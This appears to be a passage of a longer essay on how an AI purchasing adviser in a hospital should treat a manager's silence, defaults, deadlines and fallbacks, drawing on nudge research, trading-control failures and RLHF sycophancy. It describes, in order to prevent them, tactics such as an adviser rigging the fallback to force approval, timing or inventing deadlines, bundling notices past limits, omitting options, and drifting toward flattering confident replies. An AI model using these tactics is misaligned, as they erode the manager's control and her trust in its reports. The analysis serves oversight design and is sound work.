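### What silence tells the adviser

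It is tempting to treat silence as agreement. Suppose the adviser announces all 240 of the day's purchases and goes ahead with each one unless the manager objects. As before, 5% of them are wrong for the hospital. She reads ten notices carefully, objects to 90% of the wrong purchases among them, and never objects to a good one. If she says nothing about a purchase, the chance that it is wrong is

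0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 10/240) / [0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 10/240) + 0.95] ≈ 4.8%.

The chance was 5% before the adviser sent the notice, so her silence is almost no evidence about the purchase. If she read all 240 notices with the same care, her silence would lower the chance to 0.5%.

Diplomats treat silence as consent in a silence procedure, which NATO and the European Union both use. An official circulates a text that already has strong support and sets an exact deadline. The text is adopted unless a member objects in time, which avoids a meeting and a vote. The members know the rule before the text arrives, and each has staff to read it. A manager who is on the phone to a ward when the notice arrives may not know the rule or have staff to read the notice.

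The procedure also relies on some pressure, because a country that objects alone risks looking obstructive. Its silence may mean only that it didn't think objecting was worth the trouble. An adviser could put the same kind of pressure on the manager by mentioning that four wards are waiting and the finance office has already agreed. She may need to know both facts, but she should be able to object without giving a reason.

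Many committees use a quicker version, in which the chair asks for objections and, if there are none, passes the motion without a vote. The chair can see who is there to object. The adviser can at least check whether the manager opened the notice, although that doesn't prove she read it.

### Four defaults

An adviser that hears nothing can do one of four things.

| Default | Hospital example | Works well when | Goes wrong when |
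|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keep the present antibiotic supplier | The present arrangement can continue | Stock runs out, or a contract renews automatically |
| Act | Reorder the usual gloves | Mistakes are cheap and easy to undo | Nobody checks the orders afterwards |
| Act with a veto window | Order office chairs that she can cancel until Friday | She is likely to read the notice | She gets more notices than she can read |
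| Take the smallest reversible step | Pay to keep a quote open for one more day | She is likely to answer soon | The small steps add up |

Waiting for an answer can commit the hospital as firmly as acting, even though it seems the most cautious choice. If a cleaning contract renews for three years unless the hospital cancels by Friday, an adviser that waits past Friday has in effect renewed it. The adviser should therefore tell the manager what will happen, and when, if no answer comes.

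Small steps have a similar problem. Suppose a supplier charges $150 a day to keep a quote open, and the hospital would lose $2,000 if the quote lapsed. One extra day is worth buying if there is a fair chance the manager will answer. But if the adviser keeps buying extra days while she is on holiday, after two weeks it will have spent $2,100, more than the hospital would have lost by letting the quote lapse. The adviser therefore needs a limit on total spending as well as on each step.

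The case for acting without an answer is clearest when waiting any longer would make the answer useless. Some fighter aircraft, including the F-35, carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), designed to prevent pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. The system detects an imminent crash and warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes over and steers the aircraft onto a safe path, then returns control once the pilot is aware of the situation.

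Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in charge until almost the last moment, and it prevents one outcome that practically no pilot wants. It doesn't choose where the aircraft goes next. A hospital adviser does something similar if it stops a delivery of recalled fluid at night and returns the decision to the manager in the morning. If the adviser signed a three-year contract because she hadn't answered, that would be much harder to defend on the same grounds, since she may well prefer to let the offer go.

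### How strongly defaults move choices

A default takes effect when the manager doesn't answer, but it may also influence her when she does. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared a pre-selected option with one people had to choose actively. Pre-selection raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices.

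The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two went the other way. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. An adviser's default is likely to look like a recommendation, especially if the adviser has a good record.

Researchers have since disputed how far to trust such averages, because journals prefer to publish experiments that worked. The dispute began with a review of all kinds of nudges, *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), which reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (later corrected to 0.43) and 0.62 for defaults. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and cut the overall average to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of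 a choice, the group that includes defaults, their estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also found average effects near zero in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, but named defaults as an exception. The exception is only partly reassuring, because they based it on the review by Jachimowicz and colleagues, who did test for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, but warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

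Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the corrections, noting that 91% of the published estimates were positive. An average near zero then implies that a great many nudges backfired and researchers never published them. The corrections reach this conclusion partly because they assume that true effects spread evenly on both sides of the average. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Using a method without that assumption, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results alone (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60). This estimate leaves out every nudge that failed or backfired, so it doesn't measure the average effect of all nudges.

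A newer analysis of 14 meta-analyses, reported in *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), hasn't settled the matter. It found an average effect of 0.27, which was 0.29 after one correction for bias and almost zero after another. Structural nudges had the largest average effect, 0.40, but the difference from other kinds could be due to chance.

Nudges also have smaller effects outside academic journals. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, in which nudges raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in journal articles and 1.4 points in trials by two government nudge units. But the main comparison left out changes of default, so it can't show whether their effects shrink too.

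The safest reading for a designer is that a default can change a choice substantially, but nobody can predict by how much from the average effect. A default influenced a serious decision in a trial by Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*. The researchers randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three versions of a real legal form about their end-of-life care. One version had comfort already marked as the goal, another had longer life marked, and the third had nothing marked. Patients could choose any option on all three.

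| Already marked on the form | Chose comfort, among patients who completed the form | Chose comfort, counting every unreturned form as not choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% | 50% |
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| Longer life | 43% | 31% |

The stricter count in the last column almost certainly understates the effect, because some patients who didn't return the form would have wanted comfort. Even by that count, the default towards longer life made a visible difference. Halpern and colleagues suggest that many patients had no deep-seated preference, so the form helped create one.

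After the patients had returned their forms, a researcher phoned them, explained the defaults and offered to let them change their answers. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed their choice of treatment. This suggests that a chance to reverse a choice afterwards may do little to undo a default's influence. It doesn't show that an earlier warning would have failed, because the patients learned about the defaults only after completing the form.

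The dispute over averages matters only for questions the manager actually considers, since the default settles all the others whatever its psychological effect.

### A proposal and a fallback

Whoever chooses what happens after a refusal can also influence whether the principal refuses. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled this for public votes on spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An official, such as a school superintendent, makes one proposal, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The law sets the fallback, so the official can't change it. The official knows what the voters want and wants the largest budget possible, perhaps because they sincerely believe in schools.

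The same reasoning works with one principal. Suppose the hospital manager would ideally buy 50 infusion pumps, and thinks a surplus is as bad as a shortage of the same size. If she refuses the adviser's proposal, the hospital buys s pumps. She will accept a proposal of x pumps if it is at least as close to 50 as the fallback is:

|x − 50| ≤ |s − 50|.

When s is below 50, the largest proposal she will accept is therefore 50 + (50 − s), or 100 − s.

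| Pumps if she refuses | Largest proposal she will accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 45 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 |

She wants 50 pumps whatever the fallback is. With a fallback of 20, she accepts 80 because having 30 too many is no worse than having 30 too few. With a fallback of 45, she accepts no more than 55.

The assumption of equal dislike for surplus and shortage only simplifies the arithmetic. Romer and Rosenthal assume more generally that each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level in either direction. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge when the old one is in worse condition, even though the best size for a worthwhile new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition.

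Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test the model on school districts in Oregon. Each district had a fallback budget based on its spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year. The model predicts that districts that spent little in 1916 would later approve larger budgets, but the test wasn't finished yet.

The model also suggests that requiring approval for everything can backfire. In the 1970s Congress was considering zero-base budgeting, under which agencies would have to justify each programme's whole budget afresh. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies. If committees were too swamped to review each programme closely, and most members couldn't accept a budget of zero, Congress might approve whatever the agency proposed. The hospital manager would be in that position if the adviser bought no saline until she signed. A standing rule to keep buying saline at last year's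 level would protect her better, because she could refuse a larger order without leaving the wards short.

An adviser that controls both the proposal and the fallback can make refusal as unattractive as it likes. For example, it might propose buying 100 pumps, set the fallback to buying none, and truthfully report that the manager approved. The adviser should not choose both. The manager can set the fallback for each class of purchase before she sees any proposal, or she can let the existing contract stand as the fallback. If the adviser thinks a fallback is dangerous, it should raise that as a separate question.

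A fixed fallback protects a committee less. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a legislature in which one member can keep making proposals, each adapted to whatever the last vote left in place. Under a condition that holds for many kinds of policy choice, that member gets their favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback was, even though the voters look ahead. This may happen because a different majority can approve each move, as in the earlier committee of three whose votes went round in circles. A hospital committee can limit this by capping the number of proposals the adviser may make on one matter.

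### A quote that expires at five

Suppose a supplier's quote for surgical drapes expires at 5 pm and the manager hasn't replied. Letting it lapse costs the hospital $2,000, because the next best offer is dearer. The adviser estimates a 10% chance that signing would be a mistake, for example because the drapes don't fit the operating tables. A mistake would cost $30,000. The expected cost of signing is

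0.1 × $30,000 = $3,000,

so the adviser should hold.

A veto window changes the calculation. Suppose the adviser can sign at five and the manager can cancel until noon the next day. A mistake that she catches in time costs only $500. If she catches a share c of mistakes, the expected cost of signing is

0.1 × [500c + 30,000(1 − c)] = 3,000 − 2,950c.

Signing is cheaper than letting the quote lapse when

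3,000 − 2,950c < 2,000,

which means that c must be greater than 1,000/2,950, or about 34%.

The earlier invented test of the manager's review gives a rough idea of whether she would reach that level.

| How she reviews the notice | Mistakes caught | Expected cost of signing |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't open it | 0% | $3,000 |
| Ten seconds | 5% | $2,853 |
| One minute | 50% | $1,525 |
| Four minutes | 90% | $345 |

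Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of planted commands. At that rate, the cost would be about $2,600, so the adviser should still hold. The manager also has to open the notice before noon. If she spends one minute on each notice she opens, she must open at least 68% of them to catch 34% of the mistakes.

Lowering the cancellation fee helps little. Even if cancelling were free, she would still need to catch a third of the mistakes. A designer who wants to rely on a veto window should work harder on getting her to read the notice than on negotiating a lower fee.

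She may also cancel good contracts. Suppose she cancels 3% of them, and each time the hospital loses the $500 fee and the $2,000 saving. That adds 0.9 × 0.03 × $2,500 = $67.50 to the expected cost of signing and raises the share of mistakes she must catch to about 36%.

### Why a lower expected cost isn't permission

The adviser needs permission to sign even when signing has the lower expected cost, because the calculation depends on the adviser's own estimate of the chance of a mistake. If the calculation alone were enough, the adviser could lower that estimate from 10% to 6%, reducing the expected cost of signing to $1,800, and sign without any veto window. The manager would then have no chance to check the estimate before the hospital was bound.

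An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. The hospital might accept an occasional $30,000 mistake in exchange for many small savings, or a single such mistake might ruin its budget. The calculation leaves out harm to patients unless somebody decides how to count it. Those choices belong to the manager, and an unopened message doesn't mean she has made them.

She can make them in advance. If she agrees that her silence will count as permission for a particular class of purchase, the adviser acts on a decision she has actually made. Her standing rule for expiring quotes might read like this:

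| Term | What the manager agrees to |
|---|---|
| Prior consent | The adviser may sign for non-clinical supplies up to $5,000 if I don't answer. This permission ends in three months unless I renew it. |
| Notice | It must tell me the price, the fallback and its main doubt, in a message separate from routine reports. If I am away, the notice goes to my deputy. |
| Deadline | I get at least four working hours before it signs. |
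| Reversal | I can cancel until noon on the next working day by replying "stop". The hospital pays at most $500, and the adviser handles the cancellation. |

This rule would not cover the surgical drapes because they are clinical, so the adviser would have to wait for her answer. The expiry date matters because people forget permissions they gave long ago. A permission that continued until she cancelled it would itself be a default, and she might keep it for years without deciding to.

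The rule also needs a limit on how many veto windows are open at once. If all 240 purchases had one, she could only skim the notices. Even 20 notices at one minute each would take half her time. She might allow five a day and have the adviser hold any purchases beyond that. The purchasing system should enforce the limit, because an adviser that counted its own notices could combine several purchases into one notice.

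If a notice doesn't reach her, the rule doesn't permit the adviser to act. If an automatic reply shows that she is on leave, the adviser should pass the matter to her deputy, because the reply is better evidence of why she hasn't answered than any estimate of her preferences.

### Deadlines the adviser creates

The supplier set the 5 pm deadline, but the adviser decided when to tell the manager about it. The adviser may also invent deadlines, such as "please reply by noon" for an order that isn't due until Friday. It could also lead suppliers to set short deadlines by asking them for quotes that expire quickly.

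Short deadlines can strengthen defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021), which combined four experiments with four pilot studies, found that pre-selecting the desired action had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. An adviser that sets both the default and the deadline may therefore also control how strongly the default influences the person deciding.

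Asking late can help an adviser get the result it favours under either default. Suppose the quote arrives on Monday morning and the adviser first mentions it at 4:40 on Friday afternoon. The delay helps the adviser get the contract if silence means signing, or get rid of an offer it doesn't favour if silence means holding. A rule that always makes the adviser hold therefore doesn't remove its influence over the result.

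The manager can limit this by requiring every notice to state who set the deadline and when the adviser first knew about it. The purchasing system can record when the quote arrived, so she doesn't have to rely on the adviser's account. If the adviser set the deadline itself, missing it should have no effect on the purchase, and the question should return to her queue.

When an outside deadline is real but the adviser asked late, neither default is satisfactory. At 4:40 on Friday, the adviser should ask the supplier for an extension and call the manager's deputy, who can decide whether to sign. If neither responds, it should follow the fallback the manager set beforehand and tell her on Monday that it let four days pass before asking her.

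## Setting limits in advance, as in automated trading

The manager's fallback for a quote that expires on Friday works only if something applies it when nobody answers the phone. Trading firms have faced this problem for decades. Their programs can send orders within thousandths of a second, so nobody can approve each one, but the firm is still responsible for the losses. Regulators therefore require firms to decide in advance what a program may not do and to build those limits into the systems that its orders pass through.

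### The controls, from testing to reconstruction

In the US, the main rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to the markets. The EU's counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. The UK kept it after leaving the EU.

Before releasing a trading program, a firm must under RTS 6 test it away from the live market and check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, even when markets are under stress. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm also sets limits beforehand on the number of instruments the program may trade, the size and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the venues it may use. Once a year, the firm tests its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

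After release, the firm's systems check each order before it goes out. Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take the broker or a customer over a total credit or capital limit. The total matters because a faulty program can send a million orders that each look ordinary. The broker must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. It must manage the financial controls itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule is still in force and appears in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

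RTS 6 also requires a throttle that switches a program off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. The program therefore can't keep running just because nobody has objected. A firm can release an order its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it.

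RTS 6 also requires the trader in charge of the program, and a risk team that doesn't report to that trader, to watch the trading live. The firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. For serious problems, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately (called "kill functionality"), though this can't undo completed trades.

Some controls apply to the whole market. Before 3:25 pm, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

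A separate rule called limit up-limit down covers single shares. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the committee of exchanges that runs the rule, describes a price band centred on a reference price, normally the average over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share costing more than $3, the band is 5% either side for most of the day, so a reference price of $25 allows trades only between $23.75 and $26.25. When the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid rises to the top, other traders have 15 seconds to accept it. If nobody does and the trader doesn't withdraw it, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

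The committee counted 97,195 of these 15-second states in 2025 but only 10,763 trading pauses, so other traders (usually programs) resolved most of them before trading had to stop.

US exchanges are extending trading through the night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves price bands of 20% between 9 pm and 4 am, which the exchanges expect to start on 6 December 2026. Reaching the edge of a band at night won't pause trading automatically, but a share's main exchange can halt trading in it, and the halt lasts until the overnight session ends. A hospital could similarly hold an unusual order placed at 2 am until someone is at work.

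Finally, investigators need to reconstruct what happened. RTS 6 requires firms to record who changed a program, who approved the change, and when. In the US, the Consolidated Audit Trail database collects trading records across the markets. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the database's operators to delete data more than three years old, as part of changes that should save $50 million to $70 million a year, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

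### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, investigated together and published their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), which collects those findings, traces the crash partly to a single sale.

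At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "but without regard to price or time", according to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash*, an article in The Journal of Finance.

The program followed its owner's instructions, but volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

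By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The program kept selling until 2:51.

Many individual shares had no such pause. Some traded at a penny or at $100,000, because dealers had entered placeholder prices they never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

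The missing control was a price limit on the fund's own orders. A person could have added one in the 13 minutes between the start of the sale and the exchange's pause. In an earlier sale, when people entered some of the orders and the programs took account of price, the same fund needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts. But only an automatic control was fast enough to act in the last seconds before the pause.

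The fund's sale was not the only cause. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, published by the securities industry group SIFMA, also blames spoofing, in which a trader places orders they don't intend to fill, and electronic dealers who stopped quoting prices as shares fell. An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* thought no regulation could rule out another crash without "extreme measures that curtail innovation". The price bands on single shares, introduced after the crash, limit how far another one can go but don't prevent it.

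### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when one of Knight's systems went wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the facts, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the function that stopped the old code once an order was filled, and never retested the code.

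When the market opened at 9:30, 212 small customer orders set off the old code, which kept sending new orders for them long after they were filled. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

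Knight's staff had an early warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails with an error message that named the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen didn't show it.

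Technicians then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the old code run on those servers too.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, reaching $6.65 billion. An automatic stop at $2 million would have cut off the orders within roughly the first second, which no person could have done. Even an alert within five seconds, as RTS 6 now requires, would have arrived after about 7,000 trades. But someone who read the emails in the hour and a half before the market opened could have prevented all the unwanted trades, and someone could have disconnected the system soon after the open. Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect it.

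Testing, order limits, monitoring and emergency procedures all failed that morning. Knight had missed an earlier chance to fix them. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It changed the system involved but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Five months later its chief executive signed the yearly certificate without noticing that it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied.

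### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to a May 2024 final notice from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

The order system showed a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The system let the trader dismiss all the warnings at once, and the trader did so without reading them. Citigroup's other controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to a program set to sell it in portions over the rest of the day.

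The program sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and British regulators fined it £61.6 million.

Citigroup lacked a limit that would have rejected the whole basket. It had a warning instead, which left the decision to the person who had just made the mistake. The layout listed 711 warnings about single shares, which hid the fact that the order was thousands of times too big. A list that long also invites approval fatigue. The FCA found that the bank's monitoring staff took too long to escalate the alerts they received.

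Still, the trader prevented most of the damage by stopping the order when less than 1% of the $189 billion had been sold. The trader had time to do this because the program was selling slowly. A designer who wants people to be able to cancel an adviser's actions can build in a similar delay. The hospital's adviser could spread a large order over several deliveries, so that a mistake found after the first one costs much less.

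### What supervisors have found since

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covers ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they went out. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so that an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm.

The weaknesses were mostly in how people looked after the controls. Some firms hadn't written down who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well enough to question the traders. Some firms tested their programs against too narrow a range of market conditions. At others, a few staff had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse, the same problem the hospital manager faced. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two firms to provide attestations,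 which are formal commitments to put things right.

Ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA relied heavily on their self-assessments. But an organisation with an AI adviser could directly copy one practice the FCA describes. Some firms check for changes to trading programs that were wrongly labelled as minor, because these can escape the review required for any "material" change. The hospital has the same reason to check for supplier changes that its adviser has filed as routine renewals.

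### Losing to someone who doesn't wait

Every check takes time, and a firm that stops to check can lose to a faster one. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that the design of exchanges causes much of the pressure to trade faster.

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering a share at $10.01 when news raises its value to $10.05. The dealer rushes to withdraw the offer while other traders rush to buy at the old price, and whoever is faster, even by a millionth of a second, wins. Dealers protect themselves by charging everyone slightly more. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time for messages between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13.

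Budish and colleagues measured how long traders could profit from price gaps between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a matching fund in New York. As traders became faster, the median gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the average profit from each gap hardly changed.

They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them together at the single price where supply meets demand. Several traders who wanted the dealer's old offer would have to outbid each other for it. If one trader is faster than another by δ and the auctions are τ apart, the advantage matters only when news arrives in the last δ before an auction, which is a share δ/τ of the time. With an advantage of a tenth of a millisecond and an auction every 100 milliseconds, that is 0.1% of the time.

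One objection is that everybody's orders have to wait, though a tenth of a second hardly matters to a human investor. Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because an exchange that switches alone may lose business to those that still trade continuously, and exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data. Taiwan's stock exchange had long used auctions a few seconds apart but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

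The hospital manager could face a slower version of this race. Suppose a supplier offers scarce ventilator filters to the first hospital that accepts, and a rival hospital lets its AI adviser accept immediately. The manager needs four minutes to decide, so she loses every time, however good her decisions are. Eventually someone will suggest letting her adviser accept offers too.

If the supplier instead collected requests over an eight-hour day and shared out the filters at five o'clock, her four minutes would matter only when the offer arrived in the last four minutes of the day, which is less than 1% of the time (4/480). But if the question waits two hours in her queue, she misses the deadline 25% of the time, and a decision that takes a week always misses it. The interval therefore has to suit the people deciding. The manager can't set it herself, so the supplier, a group of hospitals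 or a regulator would have to. They would also have to choose how to share out the filters, because an auction would send them to the richest hospital instead of the one with the sickest patients.

### Letting the machines compete while people decide

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher writing about humanity's long-term future, has suggested a way for people to take their time without everyone else slowing down. He argues that competition pushes people to delegate to whichever AI is available first. If they could deliberate in peace, they would delegate only when they trusted an AI's judgment more than their own. Pausing competition would mean halting wars and a good deal of economic development, so he proposes to "decouple" deliberation from competition. Two people, Alice and Bob, would have AI systems that earned money and kept them safe while they worked out what they wanted.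 Alice and Bob would then tell the systems how to use the resources the systems had gained. Ideally, Alice would end up with the same resources however long she took.

A small-scale version would let the hospital's adviser reserve the filters within a second, with a right to cancel, and leave the manager to decide that afternoon whether to buy them. This works as long as the hospital can compete without committing to buy. If the supplier sells the filters only to hospitals that sign a three-year contract, the adviser can't compete for them without making the manager's decision. Christiano is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI could make easier, and he accepts that this would be "paternalistic".

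His proposal also depends on AI systems that really work for Alice. If the systems that compete best seek power for themselves, she has to choose between falling behind and strengthening a system that will eventually compete with her. He acknowledges that persuasion is also a problem, because the same conversation can help Alice think or win her over to someone else's side.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, replied that competition may be what has kept human thinking on track so far. Groups that reasoned badly used to lose to others, and without that pressure their beliefs might drift the way fashions do. He guessed that people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value through poor deliberation. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. Neither had much evidence for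 these numbers. Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check and that removing it is scary. In the hospital, a manager under no pressure might go years without deciding whether to use a single pump brand.

Christiano also expects that agreements to protect people who deliberate slowly from falling behind would have to be reached quickly, before most people had finished thinking. The terms would shape what people could choose later. So for the filters, the manager should decide beforehand what the adviser may reserve, for how long, and at what price.

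### What carries over to advice

Most of the trading controls have a workable counterpart in the invented hospital.

| Control | Version for the hospital's adviser |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Run the adviser on last year's purchases, including the weeks with shortages |
| Limits before each order | The purchasing system rejects orders over a set total per item, supplier and day |
| Live monitoring | Someone outside purchasing gets an alert if spending runs at twice its usual rate |
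| Cancelling everything | One command stops new orders and cancels those not yet shipped |
| Market-wide halt | All purchases of an item wait if its price moves 20% from its recent average |
| Reconstruction | The purchasing system records what the adviser proposed, what it left out and who approved |

Stopping an automated system is riskier for a hospital than for a trading firm. Knight would have been far better off disconnecting its system, but a hospital that cancels every order may run out of saline within days. A hospital's stop command should therefore leave the standing rules for essential supplies in force.

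Trading firms can also add up their risks because everything they hold has a price. Knight could combine its 154 unwanted positions into one total and see within minutes that it was disastrous. The hospital can limit what its adviser spends on infusion pumps, but a dollar limit can't govern which ward gets the last pumps when both the cancer ward and intensive care need them. A poor choice of supplier won't trigger an alert and may take years to show up in the wards' fault records.

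Limits on orders don't restrict advice. An adviser that leaves the best pump off the shortlist breaks none of the rules in the table, because the manager still places an ordinary order at an ordinary price.

Where nobody agrees how to measure harm, the hospital can set limits on things it can count. It could require the manager's signature for any contract longer than 12 months, whatever the price, and for any change that affects more than a certain number of patients. It could also allow only two changes of clinical supplier a week, which would give the wards time to report a problem with one product before the next arrives.

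## Training an adviser to leave the decision with the principal

A hospital's purchasing system can reject an order that breaks a limit, but it can't stop an AI adviser from leaving the best pump off the manager's shortlist. What the adviser includes depends largely on how developers trained it. If they rewarded it whenever someone approved its recommendation, that training favors leaving out anything that might lead the manager to refuse.

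### What a yes teaches

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it on written examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and often go on to train it on people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, raters choose between pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its replies higher. RLHF can encourage sycophancy, the habit of endorsing what a user already believes even when it is wrong.

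Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a mild bias among raters can become a strong one in the model. In the usual reward model, the probability that raters prefer reply y to reply z is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r is the reward. If raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Ideal training then multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales, where β measures how hard the developers push for reward.

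Suppose the hospital manager wrongly believes that a supplier delivers within a day. Before training, her adviser agrees half the time and corrects her half the time. If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another, the odds that it agrees after training are 1.5^β to 1. It agrees 60% of the time when β = 1, as the raters would like, and 88% of the time when β = 5.

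The bias doesn't always favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring reply from a set, using larger sets increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and more flattering on others.

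Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when people judge replies to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. An adviser trained on the manager's approvals would be learning from someone who judges replies to their own prompts.

As the principal tires, her approvals become an even weaker training signal. Suppose developers give the adviser one point for each approval and nothing for a refusal. If she refuses a share c of bad proposals and a share f of good ones, a good proposal scores 1 − f on average and a bad one 1 − c, a difference of only c − f. With the rough rates from Anthropic's planted commands, that difference is 0.14 points early in a session and 0.02 after fifty prompts.

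At that stage, a confident tone that makes approval three percentage points more likely adds more to the adviser's reward than being right does. A bad proposal in that tone earns 0.98, while a good one in a cautious tone earns 0.97. The next version of the adviser will then write more confidently, she may check less, and c may fall again. Mitchell and colleagues described this loop between tired overseers and training, and there is evidence for parts of it.

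### Models trained on users' reactions

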